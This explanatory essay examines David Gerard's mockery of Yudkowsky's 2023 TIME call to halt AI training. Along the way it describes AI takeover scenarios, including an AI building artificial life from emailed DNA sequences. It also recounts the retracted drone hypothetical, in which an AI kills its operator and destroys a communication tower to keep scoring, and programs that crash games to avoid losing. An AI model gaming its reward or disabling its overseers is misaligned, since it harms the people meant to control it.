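# David Gerard's response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article on halting AI

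## What did Yudkowsky's TIME article ask for, and who is David Gerard?

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an opinion article published by TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models, enforced by airstrike if necessary. The writer David Gerard mocked the article in *Crypto collapse?*, a blog post of 3 June 2023 that he wrote with the journalist Amy Castor. Gerard thinks present technology is nowhere near AI that could kill everyone, and that the people who fear it belong to a strange and well-funded subculture.

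### Yudkowsky and the people around him

TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist, someone who studies how an agent ought to choose. He had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, which means getting an AI with abilities as broad as a person's to do what its makers intend. TIME added that many regard him as a founder of the field. In 2023 he led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he had co-founded, which by then worked on the danger from advanced AI. He also founded LessWrong, a community blog where anyone with a few points from other users can publish. The subculture that grew up around the site and his writings calls itself "rationalist".

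Effective altruism is a separate movement that overlaps with the rationalists. Its members try to find what does the most good per unit of money or effort. In *Ineffective altruism*, Gerard (2023) traces the movement's ideas to a 1972 paper by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people should help distant strangers as readily as neighbours. Gerard says several groups that evaluated charities joined up under the name in the early 2010s. Some members fund ordinary aid, and others give priority to the risk from AI. Gerard is hostile to the movement, though he grants that it contains many good people who work very hard.

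Gerard reports on cryptocurrency, and he came to the subject because cryptocurrency money had made the rationalists, in his words, "annoyingly on-topic". Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, was a large donor to effective altruist causes. MIRI had cryptocurrency donors too. Gerard names Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, as its largest individual donor of recent years, after the investor Peter Thiel had paid for much of its work up to 2016.

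### David Gerard

Gerard is best known for writing about cryptocurrency. The biography on his website lists two books, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), the second about Facebook's attempt to launch a currency. He runs a news blog named after the first book, works as a Unix system administrator, and has been a volunteer spokesman for Wikipedia and for RationalWiki, a wiki that debunks pseudoscience. None of this is machine-learning research, and he doesn't claim it is. He writes about AI as a critic experienced in spotting dubious promotion.

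Gerard was familiar with the rationalists before the AI boom. By his own account, he wrote most of RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong. It imagines a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. In Gerard's telling, the AI is good and considers itself morally obliged to torture a simulation of anyone who gave too little money. Other LessWrong users promptly rejected Roko's argument, and much of the later dispute was about how Yudkowsky, as moderator, had handled the post. Gerard cites the basilisk as an example of LessWrong ideas that he finds "frankly bizarre".

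Gerard turned towards AI as a subject in the June 2023 post. He and Castor open it by saying that half of the cryptocurrency business has moved into AI and that it is "the same grift", often run by the same people. On 24 June 2024, Gerard announced a separate site, Pivot to AI, which he pitched as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", after a well-known catalogue of cryptocurrency failures. The site also has a weekday podcast, *Pivot to AI*, which had run to more than 300 episodes by April 2026. His view had not softened by February 2026, when the summary line of one post read "AI is still Crypto 2."

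### The letter Yudkowsky would not sign

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article in reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and binding on every important developer. Governments were to impose it if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

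This was a narrow request. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures when Yudkowsky's article appeared, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. No pause followed, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected one. He told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

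Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and said he respected the people who signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". Most other critics of the letter in March 2023 thought it alarmist.

### The argument

Yudkowsky begins his case in the TIME article by pointing out that more than sixty years passed between the first serious work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thinks making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it does not kill literally everyone, could easily take half that long. That would be thirty years, compared with the six-month pause proposed in the letter. He says nobody has the necessary knowledge now or is on course to have it soon.

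In most fields people can survive this kind of ignorance, because they can study their failures and try again. Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI allows no second attempt. If the first system much smarter than people has the wrong aims, everyone who could have learned from the mistake will be dead. He concludes from the ignorance and the lack of a second attempt that if anyone builds such a system under anything like present conditions, everyone will die, whoever builds it and whatever they intend. He therefore regards talk of an AI arms race as foolish, because the winning country would die with the rest.

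This argument depends on the premise that a superhuman AI with the wrong aims would be lethal, not just faulty or annoying. Yudkowsky gave his reasons the day after publication, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Training rewards a system for performing well at some task, such as predicting text, and in his view this leaves it with drives that are only loosely related to the task. If the system became far more intelligent, he argued, it would look for the state of the world that best satisfies those drives, and nearly all such states have no people in them. Even a system whose only drive was for predictable text would be dangerous, since humans are not what makes text most predictable.

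Patel objected that a model trained on human writing might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor does not become the character they play, and that a model learns to imitate everyone on the internet without being any of them. He conceded that training on human text makes a good outcome more likely, but thought the starting probability was so close to zero that the improvement hardly mattered. A reader who rejects that estimate can accept everything else in the article, including the thirty years, and still find the demands disproportionate.

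### The demands

Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide". A training run is the computation that produces a model, as distinct from running the finished model for users, and the chips that do the work are called GPUs. In the order in which he gives them, the measures are:

1. Shut down every large GPU cluster, meaning the big groups of linked processors used to train the most powerful models, and every large training run.
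2. Set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it over the years as training algorithms become more efficient.
3. Exempt nobody, including governments and militaries.
4. Conclude multinational agreements at once, so that the banned work does not simply move abroad.
5. Track all GPUs sold.
6. If intelligence services discover a new cluster under construction in a country that has not joined, fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war over it, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
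7. State openly in diplomacy that averting extinction by AI ranks above averting a "full nuclear exchange", and that the nuclear powers among the allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

Yudkowsky told Patel that the ceiling in the second item has to keep falling because AI systems would still improve under a fixed limit, though more slowly, as researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation. He also considered one exception to the ban, for AI trained only on biology problems, with no text from the internet and no ability to talk or plan, but he would drop it if it complicated matters. If the United States moved first, he wanted China to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage.

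The sixth item calls for an airstrike on a data centre only if a country outside the agreement is building a cluster there large enough for dangerous training. Yudkowsky has since agreed with critics that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and he called a declared readiness to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". The nearest precedent he offered was Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor.

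Some readers took the seventh item as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the allies should be prepared to bomb the data centre with conventional weapons *even if* its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He added that governments should announce all this in advance, because both world wars began when states were unclear about what would make them fight. The article's wording supports him on this narrow point, since running a risk of nuclear exchange is different from starting one. But the first half of the same sentence ranks preventing extinction from AI above preventing a *full* nuclear exchange, which is a lot to ask of a government even after his clarification.

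### What Yudkowsky hoped to achieve

Patel began the interview by asking what the article was for, since governments were unlikely to sign such a treaty. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unlikely. He had long assumed that the idea had no popular support, but then friends told him that when people outside the technology industry heard about the danger of AI, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He said of the article, "There wasn't a galaxy-brained purpose behind it." It seemed undignified to him not even to say what ought to be done.

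Patel worried about crying wolf and suggested saving the public's attention for a later, more frightening model. Yudkowsky accepted that the systems of 2023 were not dangerous in themselves, and he gave better than even odds that GPT-5 would not end the world. He spoke up anyway because he could not predict what the next model would be able to do, and because businesses would meanwhile build the existing models into everything, making a halt harder to call. He also argued that a halt that began with more capable models would leave less room for algorithms to improve before those models became dangerous.

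Yudkowsky mostly hoped that a halt would give time to make people smarter, by biological or other means, so that more capable humans could work on alignment. He called this a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and did not expect researchers to use the halt to solve alignment within a few years. His overall forecast was bleak: "I think we are all going to die." The article is an odd policy proposal, since its author expected governments to ignore it and published it because he believed it was true.

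### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI repeated the demand for enforcement by force in the online material accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a state insists on pressing ahead, they write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They accept that this could mean war if the other side escalates, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The tone is calmer than in 2023, and they put more weight on persuasion, arguing that leaders who understood the danger would want to sign to protect their own lives.

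The rest of the programme has become much more specific. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and making states report any run above 10^22 in advance. A new international agency would monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not own such equipment. The draft also leaves more room for exceptions than the TIME article, since the agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in international law, and in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* they call their proposals "first-draft ideas"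 for others to criticise.

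## What did Gerard say about the article, and was it accurate?

Castor and Gerard published their post on 3 June 2023, more than nine weeks after the TIME article. Gerard may have commented on the article earlier on social media, but the post is his documented response. The post is about 3,000 words long and mostly covers chatbots, investors and OpenAI. Only three sentences mention the article. In two, Castor and Gerard mock the call for airstrikes, and in the third they blame the article for the press's excitement over a false story about a killer drone. Both writers signed the whole post, so the jokes are as much Castor's as Gerard's. The material on Yudkowsky's circle probably came from Gerard, since the post refers readers to his earlier writing on effective altruism.

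### The airstrike paragraph

Before discussing the airstrikes, Castor and Gerard say that Yudkowsky has achieved nothing in life except raising money and finishing a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel. They add that, in his view, the only hope is to give MIRI all the money you have, though he doesn't ask for money anywhere in the TIME article. They then write that Yudkowsky has suggested that "we should conduct air strikes" on foreign data centres that "run unregulated AI models", and follow this with "Not that he advocates *violence*, you understand."

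Castor and Gerard present the proposal without arguing against the strikes, and trust readers to find it absurd. Their second sentence seems to answer Yudkowsky's protest on Twitter on 30 March that people were calling his treaty "violence". They imply that bombing a building in another country is violence, whatever he calls it.

They then describe a recent "AI Safety" workshop where "LessWrong AI doomers" supposedly came up with the strategy "start building bombs from your cabin in Montana", with the bombs to be mailed to OpenAI and DeepMind. The cabin refers to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to scientists and others from one. They add "In Minecraft, we presume", a reference to the internet habit of adding a video game's name to a threat to disown it.

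This is the least fair part of the passage. The only source linked for the workshop is a tweet from @xriskology, and the quoted line ends in "lol", so its writer was presumably joking too. Castor and Gerard give no sign that Yudkowsky was there or approved. But because their joke comes right after the mention of airstrikes, it makes a military policy and a letter bomb look as if the same person had come up with both.

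They then concede that Yudkowsky "is not a charlatan" but "completely sincere", and add, "This may be scarier." This sets him apart from the people they accuse elsewhere in the post of running a grift. If he is sincere, he was not exaggerating for attention and meant what he wrote about airstrikes. Judging by his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, they are right about his sincerity.

### How close is the paraphrase?

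Yudkowsky did propose being ready to bomb data centres in other countries, so Castor and Gerard have the gist. The details are looser.

Castor and Gerard write of data centres that "run" AI models, which would include the many that serve chatbots. Yudkowsky's TIME article targets training runs and the clusters that make them possible. The same chips can often do both jobs, but the paraphrase still widens the list of targets a good deal. It also leaves out his conditions, that a moratorium has already been agreed and an outsider has been caught building a cluster. Yudkowsky asks the countries in the agreement to "be willing" to strike, while Castor and Gerard write that we "should" strike. Someone who read only their version might think he wanted the bombing to begin in 2023.

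The word "unregulated" errs in the other direction, because it suggests that Yudkowsky would leave a properly regulated model alone. He wanted to stop every large training run, however well supervised. Castor and Gerard make his proposal sound like ordinary regulation with an unusually violent penalty.

They also leave out the article's most extreme clause, on nuclear war. A writer trying to make Yudkowsky look as bad as possible would have started there. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, a hostile response to the article, did start there, but it overstated his position. According to Vice, he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that carried on with the research. He had written of accepting a risk of nuclear war, which is alarming, but he had not proposed threatening anyone with nuclear weapons.

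Vice argued that the most likely targets in a real contest would be American or Chinese, and that either country would treat an airstrike on its soil as the start of a war. Castor and Gerard could have made this objection in a sentence, and it would have been more damaging than their joke about Minecraft. Their paraphrase makes the bombing sound too casual and too broad, and its omissions make the whole plan sound much less dangerous than it was. These errors look more like haste than deliberate distortion.

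### Is an airstrike under a treaty "violence"?

In his Twitter reply of 30 March, which is included in an online repost of the TIME article, Yudkowsky first concedes that all politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he writes, and an effective treaty may require sanctions that leave families starving, or even "a shooting war that kills people outright". He doubts that threatening such things is morally very different from doing them. He says he had been frank about the harm so that honest opponents could argue it was too great.

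Yudkowsky rejects the word "violence". He argues that in ordinary speech, someone who opposes violence isn't calling for a ban on all taxation or objecting when a mugging victim punches the mugger. The word usually distinguishes unlawful force from lawful force. For example, he thinks many of the laws that restrict house-building are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He adds that treating a call for a treaty as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism", presumably because it removes the distinction between lawful and unlawful force that he wants people to respect.

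This is a good answer to the workshop joke. Nothing in the article supports private citizens attacking AI companies, and a reader who sees the mail bombs as a natural extension of the airstrikes has misread it. The answer is much weaker as a response to the airstrike sentence. As Yudkowsky concedes, a treaty doesn't normally bind a country that hasn't signed it, so such a country breaks no law by building a data centre.

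Effective altruists, many of whom shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI, raised this objection at once. In the 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all*, one commenter wrote that attacking countries whether or not they had signed "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". The same commenter complained that talk of a treaty "with teeth" hid the fact that the proposal meant war. David Mathers took the proposal as a warning about "naive utilitarianism", the habit of taking drastic action because a quick calculation makes it look best.

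Others defended Yudkowsky. One asked whether a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flouted it could expect to be safe from attack, but thought diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Another noted that neither Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria nor the Osirak raid, which Yudkowsky had cited, led to a war. A commenter called Jason said both precedents were flawed because they involved a nuclear power attacking a country without nuclear weapons, and added that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

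The harshest critic in the discussion read the article accurately and traced the disagreement to the chance of doom without intervention. The commenter argued that a much higher risk of nuclear war is worth accepting if that chance is above 99%, as they took Yudkowsky to believe, but that "this plan is absolutely insane" if it is below 20%. They put it below 20% and said most AI experts did too, but were still "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI. People who had the whole text and took the danger seriously therefore reached a verdict similar to Gerard's, so his scorn for the airstrikes doesn't depend on his loose paraphrase or on thinking that the danger is science fiction.

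Yudkowsky restated his case three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), with a different test for lawful force. He says such force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and come from a short list of known sources. For instance, you know that nobody will shoot you if you pay your taxes. He also gives the example of North Korea, which he says probably has around 50 nuclear bombs. He argues that if it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the great powers should warn it plainly and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons.

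This version works better for countries outside the treaty, since a country can avoid a strike it has been warned about without having signed anything. But the test is too permissive. A state that announced it would bomb its neighbour unless the neighbour gave up a province would also be using predictable and avoidable force. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed the premise, arguing that governments often use force capriciously, so predictability doesn't distinguish state force from other force. Yudkowsky needs another reason why the coalition has the right to give the order, and his is that everybody will die otherwise. That brings the argument back to the probability the effective altruists were debating.

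In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he never wrote "bombing datacenters" and that opponents who attribute those words to him are lying. Castor and Gerard didn't use that phrase or put their paraphrase in quotation marks, so the charge doesn't apply to them directly. He also calls "nuking datacenters" a fabrication. A commenter responded with a remark from before the TIME article, in which Yudkowsky had imagined the United States and China signing a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons. Another commenter replied with his retraction. Yudkowsky had been speaking off the cuff about what a surviving world might look like, and wrote that he would "recant and apologize for that phrasing". The remark helps explain why some people read nuclear strikes into the article, though they aren't in it.

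### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The workshop joke became less funny in April 2026. Federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) allege that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on Friday 10 April, then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say he wrote in the document that he planned to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, and appeared to list the names of other AI executives. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that state prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other offences.

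Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed "the doomers" and told them to look at "what they have helped incite". Others replied that AI executives, including Altman, had also issued apocalyptic warnings. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The group said that he had no role in it and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

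A link to Yudkowsky himself is harder to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions neither him nor the TIME article. An automatically generated summary of The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman's Home Unfolded* (2026) lists theories such as his among the influences on the document. This is poor evidence that the suspect had read the TIME article, let alone taken it as an instruction.

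Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and wanted Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night". He argued mostly that such violence cannot work. If one executive, researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. He argued that only a worldwide ban could help, and that attacks on individuals make one less likely by frightening the public.

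Some of Yudkowsky's own readers found this cold. One commenter on the essay was uneasy with long arguments that terrorism would fail, when people wanted to hear that it is wrong. An argument from futility also restrains only those who accept that the violence would be futile. But Yudkowsky was answering opponents who claimed that anyone who really expected extinction would have to turn violent, and he was showing that this doesn't follow even for someone with no scruples.

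Castor and Gerard had joked that the people around Yudkowsky were drifting from airstrikes to letter bombs. The attack doesn't bear this out, since in 2026 the organised groups condemned it and Yudkowsky argued at length against any repetition. It does support a more modest worry raised by Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. Covarrubias told the Inquirer that it wasn't right to blame the AI safety community, but that arguments about stakes this high "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action", and that preventing this takes continual effort.

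### The drone that killed nobody

The second passage is about a news story that broke two days before the post. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused a strike, the drone missed out on points, so it killed the operator. Hamilton said the team then trained the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

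The society reported this in its write-up of the conference, and on 1 June Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* brought it to a wide audience. Vice first revised the story by putting quotation marks around "Kills" and stressing that no real person had died. Just after midnight it changed the story again, because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. By the morning of 2 June the society had passed on a statement from Hamilton, who said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. On 5 June, Tuquero (2023) rated the story false in a PolitiFact fact-check, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*. By then the story had also spread on Instagram.

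Castor and Gerard get all this right, and they published it two days before PolitiFact did. They also point out that Yudkowsky reacted as though the scenario he warned of were coming true, until Edouard Harris, who also works on AI safety, told him that nobody had trained a model and the whole thing was a prepared story.

They are too quick to call the scenario senseless when they ask, "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?" Nobody would do it on purpose, but a system trained to maximise a score may find a way to do so that its designers never considered. A reader made this point under the post, recalling a list of programs that had cheated at their assigned goals, including one that learned to crash a game to avoid losing. The reader also expected somebody to notice the problem in training. In his retraction, Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and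 that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that.

Castor and Gerard write that the TIME article had "fully primed" the press, and so reporters "went *wild*" over the drone. The only evidence they give is that the article came first.

The article may have primed some outlets to believe the drone story. It was widely noticed, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Vice had certainly read it, but had treated Yudkowsky's fears as a fantasy about *The Terminator*, so it seems unlikely that the article made Vice readier to believe in a murderous drone. For background, Vice's drone story used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, Altman's recent testimony in Congress, and a paper with a co-author affiliated with Google DeepMind. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel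 Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, another detailed report, quoted the open letter that Yudkowsky had refused to sign. Neither outlet mentioned him or his article in its drone report.

Two reports can't show what every editor was thinking, but they suggest a general alarm about AI in the spring of 2023, to which the TIME article was one contribution among many. A simpler explanation is that reporters found the story newsworthy without the influence of a two-month-old opinion piece, because an officer who oversaw AI testing for the US Air Force had described the killing as something that happened in a simulation, and a professional society had published his words.

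## Why does Gerard see belief in AI doom as an apocalyptic cult?

Gerard held this view before the TIME article came out. His post on effective altruism and FTX, published seven weeks earlier on 6 February 2023, has a section headed "The future robot apocalypse". There he writes that Yudkowsky "and his acolytes" fear a rogue superintelligence above all else and expect it soon. To avert it, he writes, "you must give them all the money you have", which he sarcastically calls the most effective altruism possible.

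Castor and Gerard reused the February passage in June almost sentence for sentence. They changed "mere raw materials", their description of how the AI treats humans, to "mere speedbumps", removed the acolytes, and named MIRI as the recipient of the money. They then added the airstrike proposal. Gerard already saw belief in AI doom as an apocalyptic cult, and he took the TIME article as further evidence.

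Gerard doesn't say outright in either post that belief in AI doom is a cult. In February he mentions "frankly cult-like abuses" inside effective altruism and ends by quoting a social media user who tells anyone devoting their life to 10^54 simulated minds that "you are in a cult". In June he writes of "acolytes" and "true believers". He is blunter in a Mastodon thread written after FTX collapsed, where he separates effective altruists who do some good from "rationalist AI cultists" and calls MIRI "the AI cultists' charity".

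The idea goes back further. In an early version of his RationalWiki article on LessWrong, Gerard praised Yudkowsky as smart and thought-provoking, but listed Yudkowsky's "personality cult" as the bad side of the site. TracingWoodgrains quotes this version in *Reliable Sources* (2024), a hostile essay about Gerard's work as a Wikipedia editor.

Gerard doesn't define "cult" in any of these texts. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guesses that people associate cults with five to ten traits, such as a charismatic leader and strong beliefs at odds with the surrounding society, and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. His guest rejected the label for the rationalists. Gerard seems to use the word loosely, as the host describes, so each trait has to be checked separately.

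### The end of the world and its prophet

Yudkowsky gives no date for the end of the world in the TIME article, but he quotes an email from his partner about her daughter losing a tooth, and describes the grief of thinking that the girl won't get a chance to grow up. That puts the end within a decade or so, and "imminent" is a fair word for it. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, reports an earlier and more exact forecast in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a hostile column written soon after the article. He says Yudkowsky once told him in person that everyone would be dying by "2027 or so".

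The comparison with doomsday preaching is also weaker because Yudkowsky's catastrophe is conditional. He argued that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI, and that governments could prevent this by closing the data centres, though he didn't expect them to.

Gerard has little evidence that the believers obey Yudkowsky. In June he and Castor called the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had just published a one-sentence warning about extinction, "a group of Yudkowsky's AI doom acolytes". They point out that about 90% of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. This is evidence of a shared funder, but not that the center takes orders from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also doesn't claim any private insight in the TIME article. He gives reasons and says that many researchers agree with him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, at least one commenter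 openly criticised his airstrike proposal.

The best evidence about Yudkowsky's role comes from Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people associated with the movement's most troubled groups. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community organising, keeps company with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. Several interviewees nonetheless thought that the Sequences, the essays that brought the movement together, provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads the essays as implicitly promising an art of thinking that will solve all your problems and admit you to a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this promise is false and attracts people who want a trustworthy authority to remake them. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to want to be that authority, which leaves room for others to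 take the role.

### Give them all the money you have

The text of the TIME article does not support the donation claim. Yudkowsky does not ask for money or mention MIRI in it, and his plan depends entirely on governments.

MIRI wasn't running an appeal at the time either. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) told supporters that it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to cutting back its research. It expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and wrote, "We aren't in urgent need of more funds." It still invited donations, partly to find out who would pay for its new work of warning politicians and the public. But a group intent on taking its followers' money would be unlikely to go five years without a formal fundraiser.

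In its next appeal, in December 2025, MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million. It quoted the sentence from Yudkowsky and Soares's book about everyone on Earth dying, and ended by telling donors that their support would help it "continue fighting the good fight". Gerard could fairly say that this ties the fate of the world to a request for donations.

The results of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser don't look like followers handing over everything they own. MIRI reports in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that about 350 donors gave a total of $1.8 million, and a fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The donors gave roughly $5,000 each on average, but only about 50 gave that much or more. Afterwards, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Those two gifts came to almost four times the fundraiser's total,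 including the matching money.

Gerard's claim that MIRI depends on the very rich for money is better supported. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,872 contributors over its history, but Open Philanthropy alone, which has Moskovitz as one of its main funders, has provided $15.9 million, and Vitalik Buterin has provided $5.4 million. The cryptocurrency connection is real too. MIRI says that donors with links to cryptocurrency have given substantially in boom years, and that the market's fall in late 2025 may have cost it donations.

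His complaint that MIRI "collects mathematicians and sets them to work doing very little" also has some support among people closer to the cause. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, believing it had kept most of its work secret for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. MIRI itself had concluded by 2024 that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. A donor could reasonably ask what earlier donations had achieved. But donors didn't have to give "all the money you have", and Gerard doesn't cite anyone who was told to.

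### Roko's basilisk

The donation joke is probably based partly on Roko's basilisk, the imagined AI that tortures simulations of people who gave too little. TracingWoodgrains quotes a Wikipedia discussion in which Gerard said effective altruism kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an extremely valuable form of charity.

Anyone frightened by the basilisk has to accept several odd ideas together. The AI must be able to reconstruct a person it never met, torturing the copy must matter to the original, and the AI must have a reason to carry out its threat when it is too late to change what anyone did. Gerard treats the basilisk as representative of LessWrong's thinking. TracingWoodgrains replies that most users soon forgot it, while Gerard edited his RationalWiki article on it hundreds of times.

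Yudkowsky's TIME article doesn't mention the basilisk, and his argument conflicts with it. Roko's AI is benevolent but threatens to punish people who fail to help build it, whereas the AI in the article neither loves nor hates anyone and kills people because they are "made of atoms it can use for something else". Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone from building such powerful AI, so if Roko were right, he would be among the first to be punished. The article also leaves out the 10^54 simulated minds that Gerard ridicules, since it is about people alive now and their children.

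The article also has a strange passage, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build artificial life. Solana calls this "magic, basically", but biologists can debate whether it would work, and readers can follow it without being initiated into LessWrong.

### Abuse

As evidence of the "cult-like abuses", Gerard cites a TIME report and says that effective altruism treats women as commodities. Yudkowsky's article is irrelevant to this. Brennan's evidence is much stronger than anything Gerard offered in 2023, though it concerns rationalists in particular.

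Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. The most notorious are the Zizians, a loose set of vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, some members came to believe in demons, and factions fought each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader has been accused of rape.

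Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the ideas themselves caused the harm in their groups, whereas scholars often treat a cult's doctrine as a cover for coercion. Brennan thinks the Zizians turned violent because they believed a version of decision theory in which you should always escalate when threatened.

Fear of AI also contributed, because people who expect extinction soon but lack the skills to prevent it may attach themselves to anyone who offers them a part in the effort. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians described the attraction as "a story in which they matter" and in which doing weird things is justified. This is the best evidence for Gerard's reading, and the TIME article presents the same stakes in a very concentrated form.

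Brennan also describes the wider community as "remarkably functional". She contrasts the horror stories with Benton House, the first rationalist group house, whose members also believed that the future depended on them. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by thinking of the fate of the universe. He learned to program, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity.

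In Brennan's account, groups tended to go wrong when members cut themselves off from outsiders and spent many hours at a time analyzing one another's motives, while groups with a practical task did better. If the same belief can lead to a programming job in one group and talk of demons in another, it isn't enough by itself to make a cult. Another interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Brennan has no comparison group to test this.

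### Bankman-Fried and the greater good

Gerard begins his last charge by saying that people have justified every atrocity in history as being for the greater good. His example is FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried, whose donations included money for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong's software. Gerard also cites a report that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism investigated allegations of unethical conduct at Bankman-Fried's trading firm as early as 2018 and took no action.

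Gerard's explanation of the FTX fraud fits poorly with the cult charge. He calls FTX's relationship with the movement "affinity fraud", in which a swindler wins people's trust by posing as one of them, and says it cheated sincere effective altruists as badly as it cheated FTX's creditors. But in June he and Castor call Bankman-Fried a "true believer" in AI doom. Bankman-Fried's crimes are much better evidence of what that belief does to people if he stole because of it than if he professed it to win trust. He may have done some of both, but Gerard doesn't try to work out how much.

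One of Gerard's own details suggests self-interest. Bankman-Fried's main political fund claimed to be about preventing pandemics, but Gerard says it spent its money trying to get pro-cryptocurrency candidates into safe Democratic seats.

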